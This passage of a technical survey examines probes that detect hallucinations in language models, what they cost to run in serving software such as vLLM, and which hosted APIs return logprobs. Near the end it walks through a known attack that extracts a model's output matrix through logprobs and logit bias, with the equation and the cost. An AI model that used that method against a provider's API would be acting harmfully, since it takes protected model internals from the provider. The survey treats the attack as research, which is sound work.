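Yax and colleagues then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or something that usually goes with it. They compared it with consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are:

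consistency = 1 − (entropy over the options) / ln(number of options)

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Only a detector that tracks accuracy can distinguish these two cases.

On medical topics that Qwen3.5-9B had not trained on, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero because it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

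The likely reason is that the arithmetic test was close to the training data. Yax and colleagues kept whole categories of question out of training, but one category of easy calculations resembles another far more than ophthalmology resembles the rest of medicine. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine questions, confidence again followed consistency. The further a question was from the training questions, the more confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

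The models also learned to follow consistency earlier in training than accuracy. When the researchers placed the probe at the middle of the model instead of the end, it still followed consistency but lost most of its ability to follow accuracy. They suggest that a model can estimate how consistently it would give an answer on any subject, but needs examples to learn where its consistent answers tend to be wrong.

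This fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that semantic entropy probes transfer better than probes trained on correctness labels. It also suggests that, on unfamiliar questions, a detector will miss the wrong answers that a model gives confidently every time. The evidence is limited to multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning, and results may differ for long answers.

### Does varied training data solve the problem?

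Researchers may have trained these probes on too narrow a range of examples. If the probes fail because questions are too far from the training data, training on many subjects and tasks should leave fewer such questions. Obeso and colleagues' results support this to some extent, since their probes transferred better from varied long answers to trivia than from trivia to long answers.

Ravi and colleagues provide similar evidence from a detector that reads text instead of hidden states. They trained Llama 3 70B to judge answers, using 600 examples from each of four data sets. Training raised its accuracy from 73% to 81% on a fifth data set of questions about financial reports. But GPT-4o had created the errors in that set in the same way as many of the training errors, so the result doesn't show that the detector works on new kinds of error. On RAGTruth's natural errors, accuracy fell from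 84% to 80%, even though the training data included RAGTruth examples. Calling every answer supported would have scored 82%. Training on another 2,000 RAGTruth examples raised the accuracy to 86%.

Training on many subjects may therefore not be enough. One of Yax and colleagues' training sets covers many scientific subjects, yet confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy on the subjects they left out. The training data probably also needs to include the kinds of error the detector will have to catch, in text written by the model it will monitor.

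In the PARALLAX study, two supervised probes, SAPLMA and the PARALLAX probe, were tested on HaluBench and beat most methods that need no labels, across a wide range of models. On TruthfulQA, both came close to their best scores with only 250 labelled examples. If a few hundred examples are enough, a developer could label answers from the application itself and train a probe on them. This is a good argument for supervised probes, but a probe trained on other data may still not work.

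A detector that follows consistency can still catch many errors. Across all the models and data sets in Yax and colleagues' experiment, trained confidence still correlated fairly strongly with accuracy on the held-out topics. The more often a model is right, the better its consistency predicts a correct answer.

### Little evidence on leading commercial models

None of these studies used hidden states from a leading commercial model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they did not test proprietary APIs, and their largest model has 72 billion parameters. The models in *The Illusion of Progress* have 7 or 8 billion, and Yax and colleagues chose models small enough to fit on one graphics processor. Outside researchers cannot run a probe on a model whose weights are private, and the companies that could do so have published very little.

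The older exceptions are narrower. Kadavath and colleagues studied self-evaluation in Anthropic's own models in 2022, and OpenAI published calibration results for GPT-4 in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies, but that method needs only text. These results do not show whether a probe would work on a current commercial model or keep working after the provider updated the model.

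Results from smaller models do not establish whether the detectors work outside the tests they were built on. In the PARALLAX study, larger models tended to give better results on TruthfulQA, but model size made little difference on HaluBench.

Stronger models also make fewer errors, which makes a detector's warnings less reliable. In RAGTruth, 66% of Mistral 7B's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 14% of GPT-4's. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, whichever model wrote them. About 93% of its warnings about Mistral would be correct, but only about 53% of its warnings about GPT-4. Its AUROC would be the same for both models if it ranked their answers equally well, so a good score on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many warnings would be false alarms with a stronger model.

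## What do these signals cost to compute in a hosted service?

A detector that works in an experiment may still be too slow or too expensive for a service with many users. Most internal signals need little extra arithmetic. Token probabilities and linear probes add almost nothing to the work of running the model, whereas sampling ten answers can multiply it by ten. Less obvious overhead comes from moving signals off the chips that run the model and from interrupting software designed to run continuously.

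### How a service runs one model for many users

A hosted service runs its model through serving software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program. At each step, the chips must read all the model's weights from memory. The software combines tokens from many requests into one batch so that the requests share a single read.

Batching makes it harder to tell which request each hidden state belongs to. As Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent*, each layer processes one long table whose rows come from different requests. Suppose a step handles tokens 1,001 to 1,500 from the middle of user A's prompt, plus one new token each for users B and C. A's tokens fill the first 500 rows, B's token is in row 501 and C's is in row 502. The arrangement changes at the next step, so the detector has to match rows to requests again. A mistake would attach one user's score to another user's answer.

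The software also keeps a cache of the keys and values for past tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, or 3.3 GB for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Any memory a detector uses leaves less room for this cache, so the service can handle fewer users at once.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, too much for a chip with 80 GB of memory, so the software usually splits every layer across several chips. Each chip computes some of the attention heads, and the chips then add up their results so that each holds the complete hidden state. A probe that reads the hidden state can therefore run on any one chip, but a detector that uses every attention head has to collect data from all of them.

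### The arithmetic for one token

Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, 64 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 8,192 numbers. Generating a token takes about 140 billion operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A linear probe on one layer does one multiplication and one addition for each of the 8,192 numbers, about 16,000 operations in total, or one for every 8.5 million the model performs.

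The table compares the extra cost per generated token, assuming two bytes per number for hidden states and attention weights.

| Signal | Extra operations | Data to copy or store |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 logprobs | almost none | 160 bytes |
| Linear probe, one layer | 16,000 | 16 KB |
| Linear probe, all layers | 1.3 million | 1.3 MB |
| Small transformer (30 million parameters), one layer | 60 million | 16 KB |
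| All attention weights, 10,000 tokens of context | 13 billion | 102 MB |
| Ten sampled answers | 1.4 trillion | – |

Logprobs take almost no extra compute because the model already calculates them, and a detector that uses them can be small. *HALT* (2026), not the hidden-state detector of the same name, uses a network with 5 million parameters to analyse how the top 20 logprobs change over an answer, which adds about 10 million operations per token.

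Sampling adds proportionally less computation when the prompt is long, because the service can process the prompt once and reuse the cache for every sample. Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and each answer has 200. One answer requires processing 2,200 tokens, and ten more bring the total to 4,200, which is 1.9 times as many. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the total rises from 300 to 2,300, nearly eight times as many. The actual increase in machine time is closer to the upper limit of ten extra generations than these ratios suggest, because generated tokens take more machine time than prompt tokens, which the software processes in large groups.

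The service can generate the ten answers in the same batch, so the user may not wait much longer. But the extra answers take up batch slots that could have gone to other users' requests. Computing semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers. If all ten differ in meaning, this takes 90 runs of the entailment model, because each of the 45 pairs must be checked in both directions.

### Why attention weights are expensive

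Unlike the other signals that need only one answer, attention weights can take a lot of memory to store. With 10,000 tokens of context, each of the model's 5,120 heads has 10,000 weights for every new token. Storing the prompt's weights as well would take about 500 GB, because each prompt token has its own weights on all the tokens before it.

Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention never store the full set of attention weights. They go through the earlier tokens in blocks, add each block's contribution to a running total, and discard the weights. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* notes that neither vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states nor the project's own, broader tool can capture attention weights without changes to the attention program.

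A detector can recompute the attention weights from the queries and keys, which for all heads takes the 13 billion operations in the table, about 9% of the model's own work. RAUQ, which uses one head per layer, would need only about 0.2 billion. Lookback Lens uses every head but needs only each head's total weight on the source. A modified attention program could compute these totals as it runs and return about 10 KB per token instead of 102 MB. Someone would have to write that program and keep it as fast as the original.

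### How the published measurements compare

Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their hidden-state detector, HALT, adds less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate a single token. The detector sizes they list only partly support this. Their smallest transformer detector has 4 million parameters and uses about 8 million operations per token it reads, which is 0.06% of what a 7-billion-parameter model uses. Their largest, with 30 million parameters, uses 0.4%. The detector reads every token of the question, so for a 20-token question the smallest version uses about 1% of the computation needed to generate one token.

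These computations are still tiny compared with generating a whole answer, and the detector can run while the model generates it. If the question looks safe, the user waits no longer than usual. If it looks risky, Bhatnagar and colleagues estimate that the service can send it to a stronger model after a delay shorter than the time needed to generate one token.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report much longer times. On Llama 3.3 70B, a detector based on logprobs took 2.1 milliseconds per prompt, SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds, and the PARALLAX probe took 1.2 seconds. SAPLMA is a linear probe on one layer, and its 16,000 operations take an ordinary processor only a few microseconds, so the arithmetic accounts for almost none of the 111 milliseconds.

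The PARALLAX probe used 4.2 GB of memory, although its 49,164 weights take up less than 1 MB, which suggests another explanation. The test code was probably handling the whole data set at once, and the times may even include fitting the probes. These figures are therefore a poor guide to the computing resources the same probes would need in a service.

The timings also don't include running the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that extracting hidden states takes 9.6 milliseconds per prompt, but elsewhere they describe this as time spent loading from disk. The loading took 15.6 seconds in total, or about 9.5 milliseconds for each of the 1,634 test items.

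They estimate that SelfCheckGPT, which needs ten more answers, takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt. (A GPU is the type of chip that runs most language models.) That seems high even for their own equipment. EigenScore also samples ten answers, and they call it their slowest baseline, at about six hours per data set, or 43 seconds per prompt with 500 prompts. The two figures could be compatible if the ten minutes are the total across several GPUs.

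### Why a small computation can cause a long delay

Serving software records the operations in a step as a "CUDA graph", which the GPU can replay at full speed without waiting for instructions from the server's main processor. The easiest way to read a hidden state is with a hook, a piece of Python code that runs when a layer finishes. But Python runs on the main processor, so replaying the graph skips the hook. The sample code for vLLM in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) therefore has to turn CUDA graphs off, which slows generation for every user, however small the probe is.

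Copying data from the GPU to the main processor also causes a delay. Suppose a server generates 2,000 tokens per second. One layer's hidden states take up 33 MB per second, and those of all 80 layers take up 2.6 GB per second. A fast PCIe connection carries roughly 64 GB per second, so both fit easily. The attention weights at 10,000 tokens of context would take up about 200 GB per second and would not fit. Prompts need more bandwidth than answers because the server processes them faster. At 50,000 prompt tokens per second, the hidden states of all layers would fill the connection.

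Running the probe on the GPU avoids most of this copying, since only a score of a few bytes per token has to leave the chip. It also lets the service score the whole batch in one operation. Khatri's formula shows why that matters when the service instead waits for a probe on the main processor:

added delay per step ≈ number of hidden states checked × (time to copy one + time to score one)

Suppose copying a hidden state takes 0.05 milliseconds, scoring it takes 0.02, and a probe checks three layers. For a single user, the delay is 0.21 milliseconds, which hardly matters if a step takes 30 milliseconds. A batch of 100 users has 300 hidden states to check, so the delay grows to 21 milliseconds. Everyone in the batch has to wait, including users whose answers the service isn't checking.

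Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, reduced these delays with a tool called DMI-Lib, which makes copying part of the CUDA graph. It copies the data to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate process then moves it to the main processor while the model keeps running. This slowed generation by 0.4% to 6.8% on a prepared set of requests, and by about 6% on average under moderate live traffic. The other tools they compared added 2 to 15 times as much delay.

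Even 6% is far more than the arithmetic of a linear probe alone would add. But DMI-Lib can copy hundreds of signals in each forward pass, so a service that needs only one layer should be able to get below 6%. If the data arrives faster than the connection can carry it, the operator must either slow the model down or leave some requests unchecked.

Reading a signal can also change the output slightly. Yu and colleagues found that copying queries or keys at 16-bit precision changed the output because it prevented the software from merging some operations, which altered the rounding. They found that copying hidden states left the output identical to the last bit.

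### Getting signals out of vLLM

vLLM returns logprobs for the most likely tokens at each position, up to a limit set by the operator. According to *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a token outside that group has no logprob in the output at all. Another thread, *How to get probs directly*, adds that the logprobs come from the model's raw output, before any further processing. If a service samples at a temperature of 0.7, the logprobs therefore describe the original probabilities and not the ones it sampled from.

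Hidden states are harder to return because of their size. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the hidden states from four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 268 MB for a text of 8,000 tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, they would take up twice as much. vLLM has had a built-in extraction feature since version 0.18, but it writes the hidden states to a file and returns only the file's location.

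The first version saved hidden states only for the prompt. vLLM's current documentation, *Hidden State Extraction*, includes an option to save them for the answer too. According to the documentation, operators must turn off chunked prefill, which splits long prompts over several steps so that they don't delay other users' requests. The documentation recommends the feature for training other models and for offline analysis. The feature is a practical way to collect training data for a probe, but it is too slow for a detector that has to stop an answer midway.

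IBM's plug-in *vLLM.hook* can save just the last token's hidden state, in a time that does not grow with prompt length. That is enough for a probe that reads the end of a question or an answer. IBM also notes that vLLM's own feature leaves less memory for the cache.

Khatri's library, Undercurrent, runs probes inside vLLM during generation. Generation can either wait for a probe's score before the next token or continue while the probe runs in the background. A background probe has a queue of 32 hidden states by default. If the probe falls behind, the library discards the oldest states, and their tokens never get a score. When generation waits for a probe, the operator can set a time limit and choose whether to continue or stop if the score is late. A stop takes effect only after at least one more token, because vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests.

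In vLLM's version of the Llama models, a layer returns two vectors that have to be added to get the hidden state. A simple hook would take only the first, which is the output of the feed-forward network. This mistake is easy to miss because the probe would still produce scores. Undercurrent adds the two vectors and stops with an error if a layer returns anything unexpected. Since it relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, it supports only one minor release, 0.28. By default, it also doesn't run on a model split across several chips, which is a serious limitation for a 70-billion-parameter model.

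### Speculative decoding

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one forward pass. Schmitt-Ulms puts the speed-up at two to five times, with the largest gains when batches are small.

A probe on the large model still works, but it must ignore the rejected tokens. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens and the large model accepts the first two. The large model has already computed hidden states for all four, but the user will never see the last two tokens. The scores for tokens accepted in the same step also arrive together, so a detector can't stop the answer between them.

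An undated forum thread, *Does the vLLM v1 support Speculative Decoding now?*, says that an early version of vLLM's current engine could not return logprobs during speculative decoding. vLLM's feature for extracting hidden states installs a dummy draft model to store them, and this appears to take the place of a real draft model. A service that used the feature on live traffic might therefore lose the speed-up from speculative decoding, which would slow generation far more than any probe would.

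### Do probes work on quantised models?

Quantisation stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB. The hidden states usually stay at 16 bits, so the amount of data to copy doesn't change, but rounding the weights could destroy the signal.

Aiersilan tested linear probes on 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using a single consumer GPU with 8 GB of memory. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 across four data sets. Small neural networks raised it by at most 0.01, so a service would gain little from a larger probe. Using one fixed layer per model, instead of the best layer for each data set, lowered the AUROC by no more than about 0.02.

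These scores show that useful information survives quantisation, but not how much is lost, because the full-precision models weren't tested for comparison. They also provide little evidence about detecting a model's own errors, because the benchmarks supplied the answers. On TruthfulQA, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.91, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version of SAPLMA scored 0.66 on a 4-bit copy of the same model. That gap must come from differences in how the two studies trained and tested their probes, because quantisation can't explain it.

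Quantisation can also make some hidden states unusable. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found invalid values instead of numbers in some hidden states from a 4-bit version of Qwen3-32B, and had to repeat the extraction at 8 bits. A service should therefore train and test its probe on the exact version of the model it runs.

### Retraining after a model update

A probe's weights are fitted to the hidden states of one model. After an update, the same position in the hidden-state vector may carry different information, so the old probe's scores can become meaningless without any visible failure. The updated model will also make different mistakes.

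Labelling accounts for most of the cost of retraining. Obeso and colleagues paid $0.70 per long answer, and at that rate, labelling 2,000 answers for a linear probe would cost around $1,400 at each update. If the answers average 500 tokens, running the new model over all million tokens takes minutes on a large server, and fitting a linear probe is quick. Storing the hidden states for those tokens takes 16 GB for one layer, or 1.3 TB for all 80.

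A provider can save money by running old labelled answers through the updated model. This is a reasonable starting point because Obeso and colleagues' LoRA probes usually lost little accuracy on another model's text. The provider still needs to label some answers from the updated model to check the probe and reset its threshold.

Long documents can make training a probe much more expensive. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on prompts of up to a million tokens. The hidden states did not fit in the chips' memory, and loading them in parts made training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts. They avoided most of this expense by designing probes that learned from short prompts and still worked on long ones. When a probe uses only one layer, they recommend storing the hidden states on disk so that researchers can try many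 designs without running the model again.

### Probes that already run in live services

Google and Anthropic both use probes on the hidden states of their commercial models to detect misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. This is good evidence that a probe takes little enough compute for a large service to run, but not that it would catch the service's hallucinations, because these probes do not detect factual errors.

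Kramár and colleagues at Google developed probes that check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products. Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to check the prompt. They also tried sending a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe was unsure. In their tests, this combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error margins were wide. The saving is hard to check because the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

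Some of these probes learn how much weight to give each token, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev's does. This looks expensive for long texts, because every new token changes the weighted average. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe doesn't need to start again each time:

score = (sum of weight × value over all tokens) / (sum of weights)

The service only needs to keep the two sums for each of the probe's heads. For example, if the sums are 6 and 4, the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A new token with weight 1 and value 4 changes the sums to 10 and 5, so the score becomes 10/5 = 2. The work per token stays the same however long the text becomes.

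Anthropic's first system for blocking dangerous requests used separate language models to check prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these checks added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a cheaper system in which a linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a language model. They estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

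They tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of a language model that checks every exchange, and 3.5% of the computation of their version of the earlier system. If that version added about as much to the computation needed to run the model as the original did, the new system adds less than 1%.

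A similar system for factual errors would probably save less, because factual errors are much more common than attempts to build weapons. If a probe flagged 30% of answers, the second stage would run more than five times as often as Anthropic's. It might also have to search the web instead of just reading the text. At Obeso and colleagues' $0.70 per long answer, checking 30% of answers would add an average of $0.21 to the cost of each answer.

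## Which signals do hosted APIs return, and why are others withheld?

Hosted APIs show developers little of what happens inside a model, and computing costs don't explain why. Returning logprobs costs a provider almost nothing, and older models from OpenAI and Google did it, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3 models don't. Since September 2026, several companies have instead sold probabilities for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These help with sorting and routing, but they don't measure the uncertainty of text that a model has written.

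### OpenAI's models

Requests for logprobs generally fail with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a hidden chain of reasoning before they answer. A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, says this began with o1-preview, the first such model. The developer who started the thread had used logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents, but lost access to them after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

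Logprobs later came back in part. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.1 answers without reasoning by default. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that with reasoning off, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the logprob of each token in the answer. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives at each position, but the other three gave a server error when asked for two or more. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini. A request that set the number of alternatives but left out a second setting got a normal answer with no logprobs and no warning.

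A developer could still have computed perplexity and the lowest token probability on all four models, because both use only the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Entropy and claim-conditioned probability also require the probabilities of alternative tokens, so an application that relied on either measure would have stopped working after a routine change of model.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, does not return logprobs, according to the changelog. Developers also can't turn off its reasoning or set its temperature. The fixed temperature affects methods that compare sampled answers, because these methods are sensitive to how much the samples vary.

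It is less clear whether the cheaper GPT-6 models return logprobs. The release notes for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra don't mention logprobs. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna reasoning models, and one of its error messages reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", so these two probably don't return them either, at least while reasoning. A developer can check with a single request, but should repeat the check after every update.

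### Google, Anthropic and hosts of open-weight models

Google promoted logprobs in 2025 but had dropped them from its newer models by August 2026. In a July 2025 guide, Dong announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, and suggested sending a classification to a person when the two most likely labels have similar logprobs. In Dong's example, "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.02 and "Positive" has −4.82. The difference of 4.80 means the model gives "Neutral" about 120 times the probability of "Positive", so the application can accept "Neutral".

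The feature then stopped working on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, report that it had worked until that day, and one says it stopped on Gemini 2.5 too. The loss on Gemini 2.5 seems to have been temporary or partial, because J_Kvt, a developer writing after the release of Gemini 3.6 Flash, still got logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash, through either Vertex AI or Google's AI Studio.

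J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether the feature would return. The reply, from August 2026, was that it was "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". It included no reason or plans. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, though the error message on Vertex AI is consistent with this one. The reply covers only the 3.X models, so a developer would have to test Gemini 4 separately.

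Anthropic had no logprobs to withdraw. As of 2025, its Messages API, the usual way to call Claude, had no option for them.

Companies that host open-weight models have less to protect, because anyone can download the parameters. In 2025, hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI returned logprobs for many of these models. But to read hidden states, a developer generally has to run the model on a rented or owned server.

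### Endpoints that return a probability

OpenAI's changelog through early November 2026 lists no score for factual errors, from hidden states or any other source. Google and Anthropic run probes on hidden states, but they built them to catch misuse. The nearest thing a developer can buy may be Jev, a model TypeSafe AI launched on 15 September 2026.

Jev returns numbers instead of text. As TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* explains, a developer sends a text and a list of questions about it, and Jev answers each question separately. The company calls the text the "state", which has nothing to do with hidden states. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes the three types of question and notes that "noul", the name for a yes-or-no question, is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution.

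OpenAI followed with the Decisions API, which entered beta on 6 October and became generally available on 22 October. It runs on GPT-6 Luna and offers the same three types, as Willison noted on the day of the beta in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026).

| | Jev | Decisions API |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | "noul": a number from 0 to 1 | "predicate": the probability that a condition is true |
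| Fixed options | "choice": one option, with a probability for each | "choice": one of the developer's options |
| Rating | "score": a position on a described scale | "score": a rating against ordered levels |
| Input | text and structured data | text, images and structured data |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.042 | $0.10, or $0.01 if cached |
| Price of output | free | free |

Both are fast because they produce a few numbers instead of a string of tokens. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives a median response time of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds for Jev. In one recorded example, Jev answered four questions about a support ticket in 0.45 seconds, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to answer them in text. OpenAI reports in *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) that its endpoint is up to ten times as fast as GPT-6 Luna writing a reply.

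Early customers quoted in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) report similar gains, though OpenAI chose which testimonials to publish. The software company Sierra gets 95% of its answers in under 280 milliseconds. Box, which stores business documents, found that the endpoint routed insurance certificates about five times faster with the same accuracy, but it tested only 30 cases.

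The Decisions API saves less money than time. GPT-6 Luna's input tokens cost $0.10 per million through either API, so the only saving is the ordinary API's charge of $0.50 per million output tokens. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a reply of 100, the cost falls from $0.00025 to $0.00020. Ramp, a finance company, reports a saving of 30%.

### Where the probabilities come from

TypeSafe has not published Jev's design. The best public account is *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026), in which an outsider made 10,000 requests and inferred the design from how the response time changed with the input. Hume suggests that Jev is an ordinary transformer with its last stage replaced. It reads the text once, and each question then gets its own branch of the computation, which can attend to the text but not to the other questions. At the end of each branch, a trained function turns the hidden state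 into probabilities.

This would explain why extra questions take so little time. Suppose a document has 8,000 tokens and a developer asks 50 questions of 40 tokens each. Separate requests would process 50 × 8,040 = 402,000 tokens, whereas reading the document once for all the questions would process only 8,000 + 50 × 40 = 10,000. If Hume is right, Jev works much like a probe on hidden states, except that its makers may have trained the whole model for this purpose. Hume calls the account speculative.

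A simpler method needs no special training. It puts the options in the prompt as A, B and C, reads the model's logits for those letters, and applies the softmax to only those logits. NOT JEV's *Decision model in your browser*, an independent demonstration, does this with small open-weight models. On 102 public test cases from TypeSafe, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84.5%, compared with a published 88.3% for Jev. There are too few cases to be sure that Jev is better.

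NOT JEV warns that such probabilities cover only the options offered. In the earlier example, a model gave Canberra a probability of 0.705, Sydney 0.260 and Melbourne 0.035. If a developer offers only Sydney and Melbourne, the softmax gives Sydney 0.260 / (0.260 + 0.035), or 0.88. The model then appears fairly confident in a wrong answer that it would not have chosen over Canberra. Adding an option such as "none of these" helps if the model uses it.

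The probabilities also need checking on real data. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a test in which Jev sorted customers' messages into 77 categories. Jev's answers were right 97.5% of the time when its score was 1.0, but only 44% of the time when the score was between 0.6 and 0.7. Adjusting the scores with a single temperature, chosen using 50 labelled messages, cut the calibration error by a third. The test cost $0.094. It covered one task with an unusually large number of options, so results might be better or worse for yes-or-no questions.

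*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef alongside Jev and the Decisions API. Husain and Saha have seen developers act on any probability above 0.50 without testing whether that threshold suits the task. This is risky because, according to Islam's figures, most of the answers that Jev scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were wrong.

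Willison worries instead that a bare number doesn't show what produced it. When Willison asked Jev whether each city in the San Francisco Bay Area was a "good city", Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest. A chat model would at least have given an explanation that a reader could question, even if it was unreliable.

### Why this is not a score for a written answer

When given an answer from GPT-6 Astra and asked whether it is true, the Decisions API returns a probability that GPT-6 Luna computes from the finished text alone. The probability therefore measures how plausible the answer is according to Luna. An uncertainty score computed from Astra's internals would reflect how Astra generated the answer.

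The two models' confidence can differ in either direction. Astra might output a birthday for a minor composer when its probability is spread over many dates. Luna receives only the finished, well-formed date and may rate it as plausible. Or Astra might correctly state an obscure fact that was missing from Luna's training, and Luna would then give a true statement a low probability. P(True), which asks a model to judge its own answer, at least avoids the second problem.

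The developer also has to decide what to ask. Asking "Is every statement in this answer true?" produces one number for the whole answer, which doesn't identify a doubtful detail. Asking about each detail separately is more useful, and the Decisions API allows up to 400 questions per request. But something has to split the answer into claims first, which isn't necessary with a probe that scores tokens.

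For these endpoints, TypeSafe recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds with the right context. "Does this contract set a notice period of thirty days?" qualifies if the contract is in the input. A question about a fact that isn't in the input is harder, because the model must have learned the answer in training. If the same myth was common in both models' training text, Astra will write it and Luna will then approve it.

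### Reasons that providers give, and reasons that others infer

OpenAI and Google have said that they don't return logprobs for certain models, but neither company gives a reason in the changelog or the forum reply. The forum thread on GPT-5.2 quotes an OpenAI error message, "You are not allowed to request logprobs from this model", which hints at a permission rule rather than a technical limit.

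Developers have guessed at the reasons. In the thread on GPT-5, one commenter suggests that OpenAI used a separate process to compute the logprobs it returned, so that it could hide special tokens and the probabilities of unlikely tokens. The commenter thinks OpenAI probably abandoned this approach, but offers no evidence for either claim.

The reason with the best technical support is that logprobs reveal facts about the model. Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues showed this separately in 2024. Both relied on the last step of the computation, in which the model multiplies a hidden state by a large matrix to get the logits:

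logits = W × hidden state

Suppose a model has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A hidden state of (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1 and 3, and a hidden state of (0, 4) gives 0, 4 and 4. The third logit is always the sum of the first two. An outsider who notices this pattern can tell that the three logits are computed from only two numbers, without seeing a hidden state.

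The same reasoning applies to a full-size model. Llama 3.3 70B has about 128,000 logits at each position, all computed from the 8,192 numbers in its hidden state. An outsider who collects more than 8,192 sets of logits can find the length of the hidden state by counting how many sets are independent. Further calculation recovers W, up to a change of coordinates. Logprobs work almost as well as logits, because each logprob is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every token at that position.

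An API that returns 20 logprobs per position seems to rule this out. However, some APIs also let developers add a bias to the logit of any chosen token. An attacker could add a large bias to an unlikely token, so that it appeared in the top 20, and then subtract the bias from the result:

logit of token − logit of reference = logprob of token − logprob of reference − bias

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary recovers a complete set of logits. Carlini and colleagues extracted the full matrix W from two small OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

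This leak is limited because W is one matrix out of hundreds, and the attack doesn't recover the layers before it. Providers can also block the easier version of the attack by returning logprobs that don't include the bias. The dates also suggest that leakage isn't the main reason for withholding signals. OpenAI still returned logprobs for GPT-4o, which came out after the attacks became public, and Google introduced them on Vertex AI more than a year after that. Finlayson and colleagues see a benefit for customers, who could use the pattern in the logits as a fingerprint to detect when a provider changes a model without announcing it.

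Hindering distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs, is probably a stronger motive for withholding logprobs. From one sampled answer, a competitor learns that the model wrote "Canberra". If the API also returns logprobs, the competitor can see that "Sydney" had a probability of 0.26. Estimating that probability from text alone, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, would take about 210 samples. Withholding logprobs therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it, because a competitor can still learn a great deal from ordinary text.

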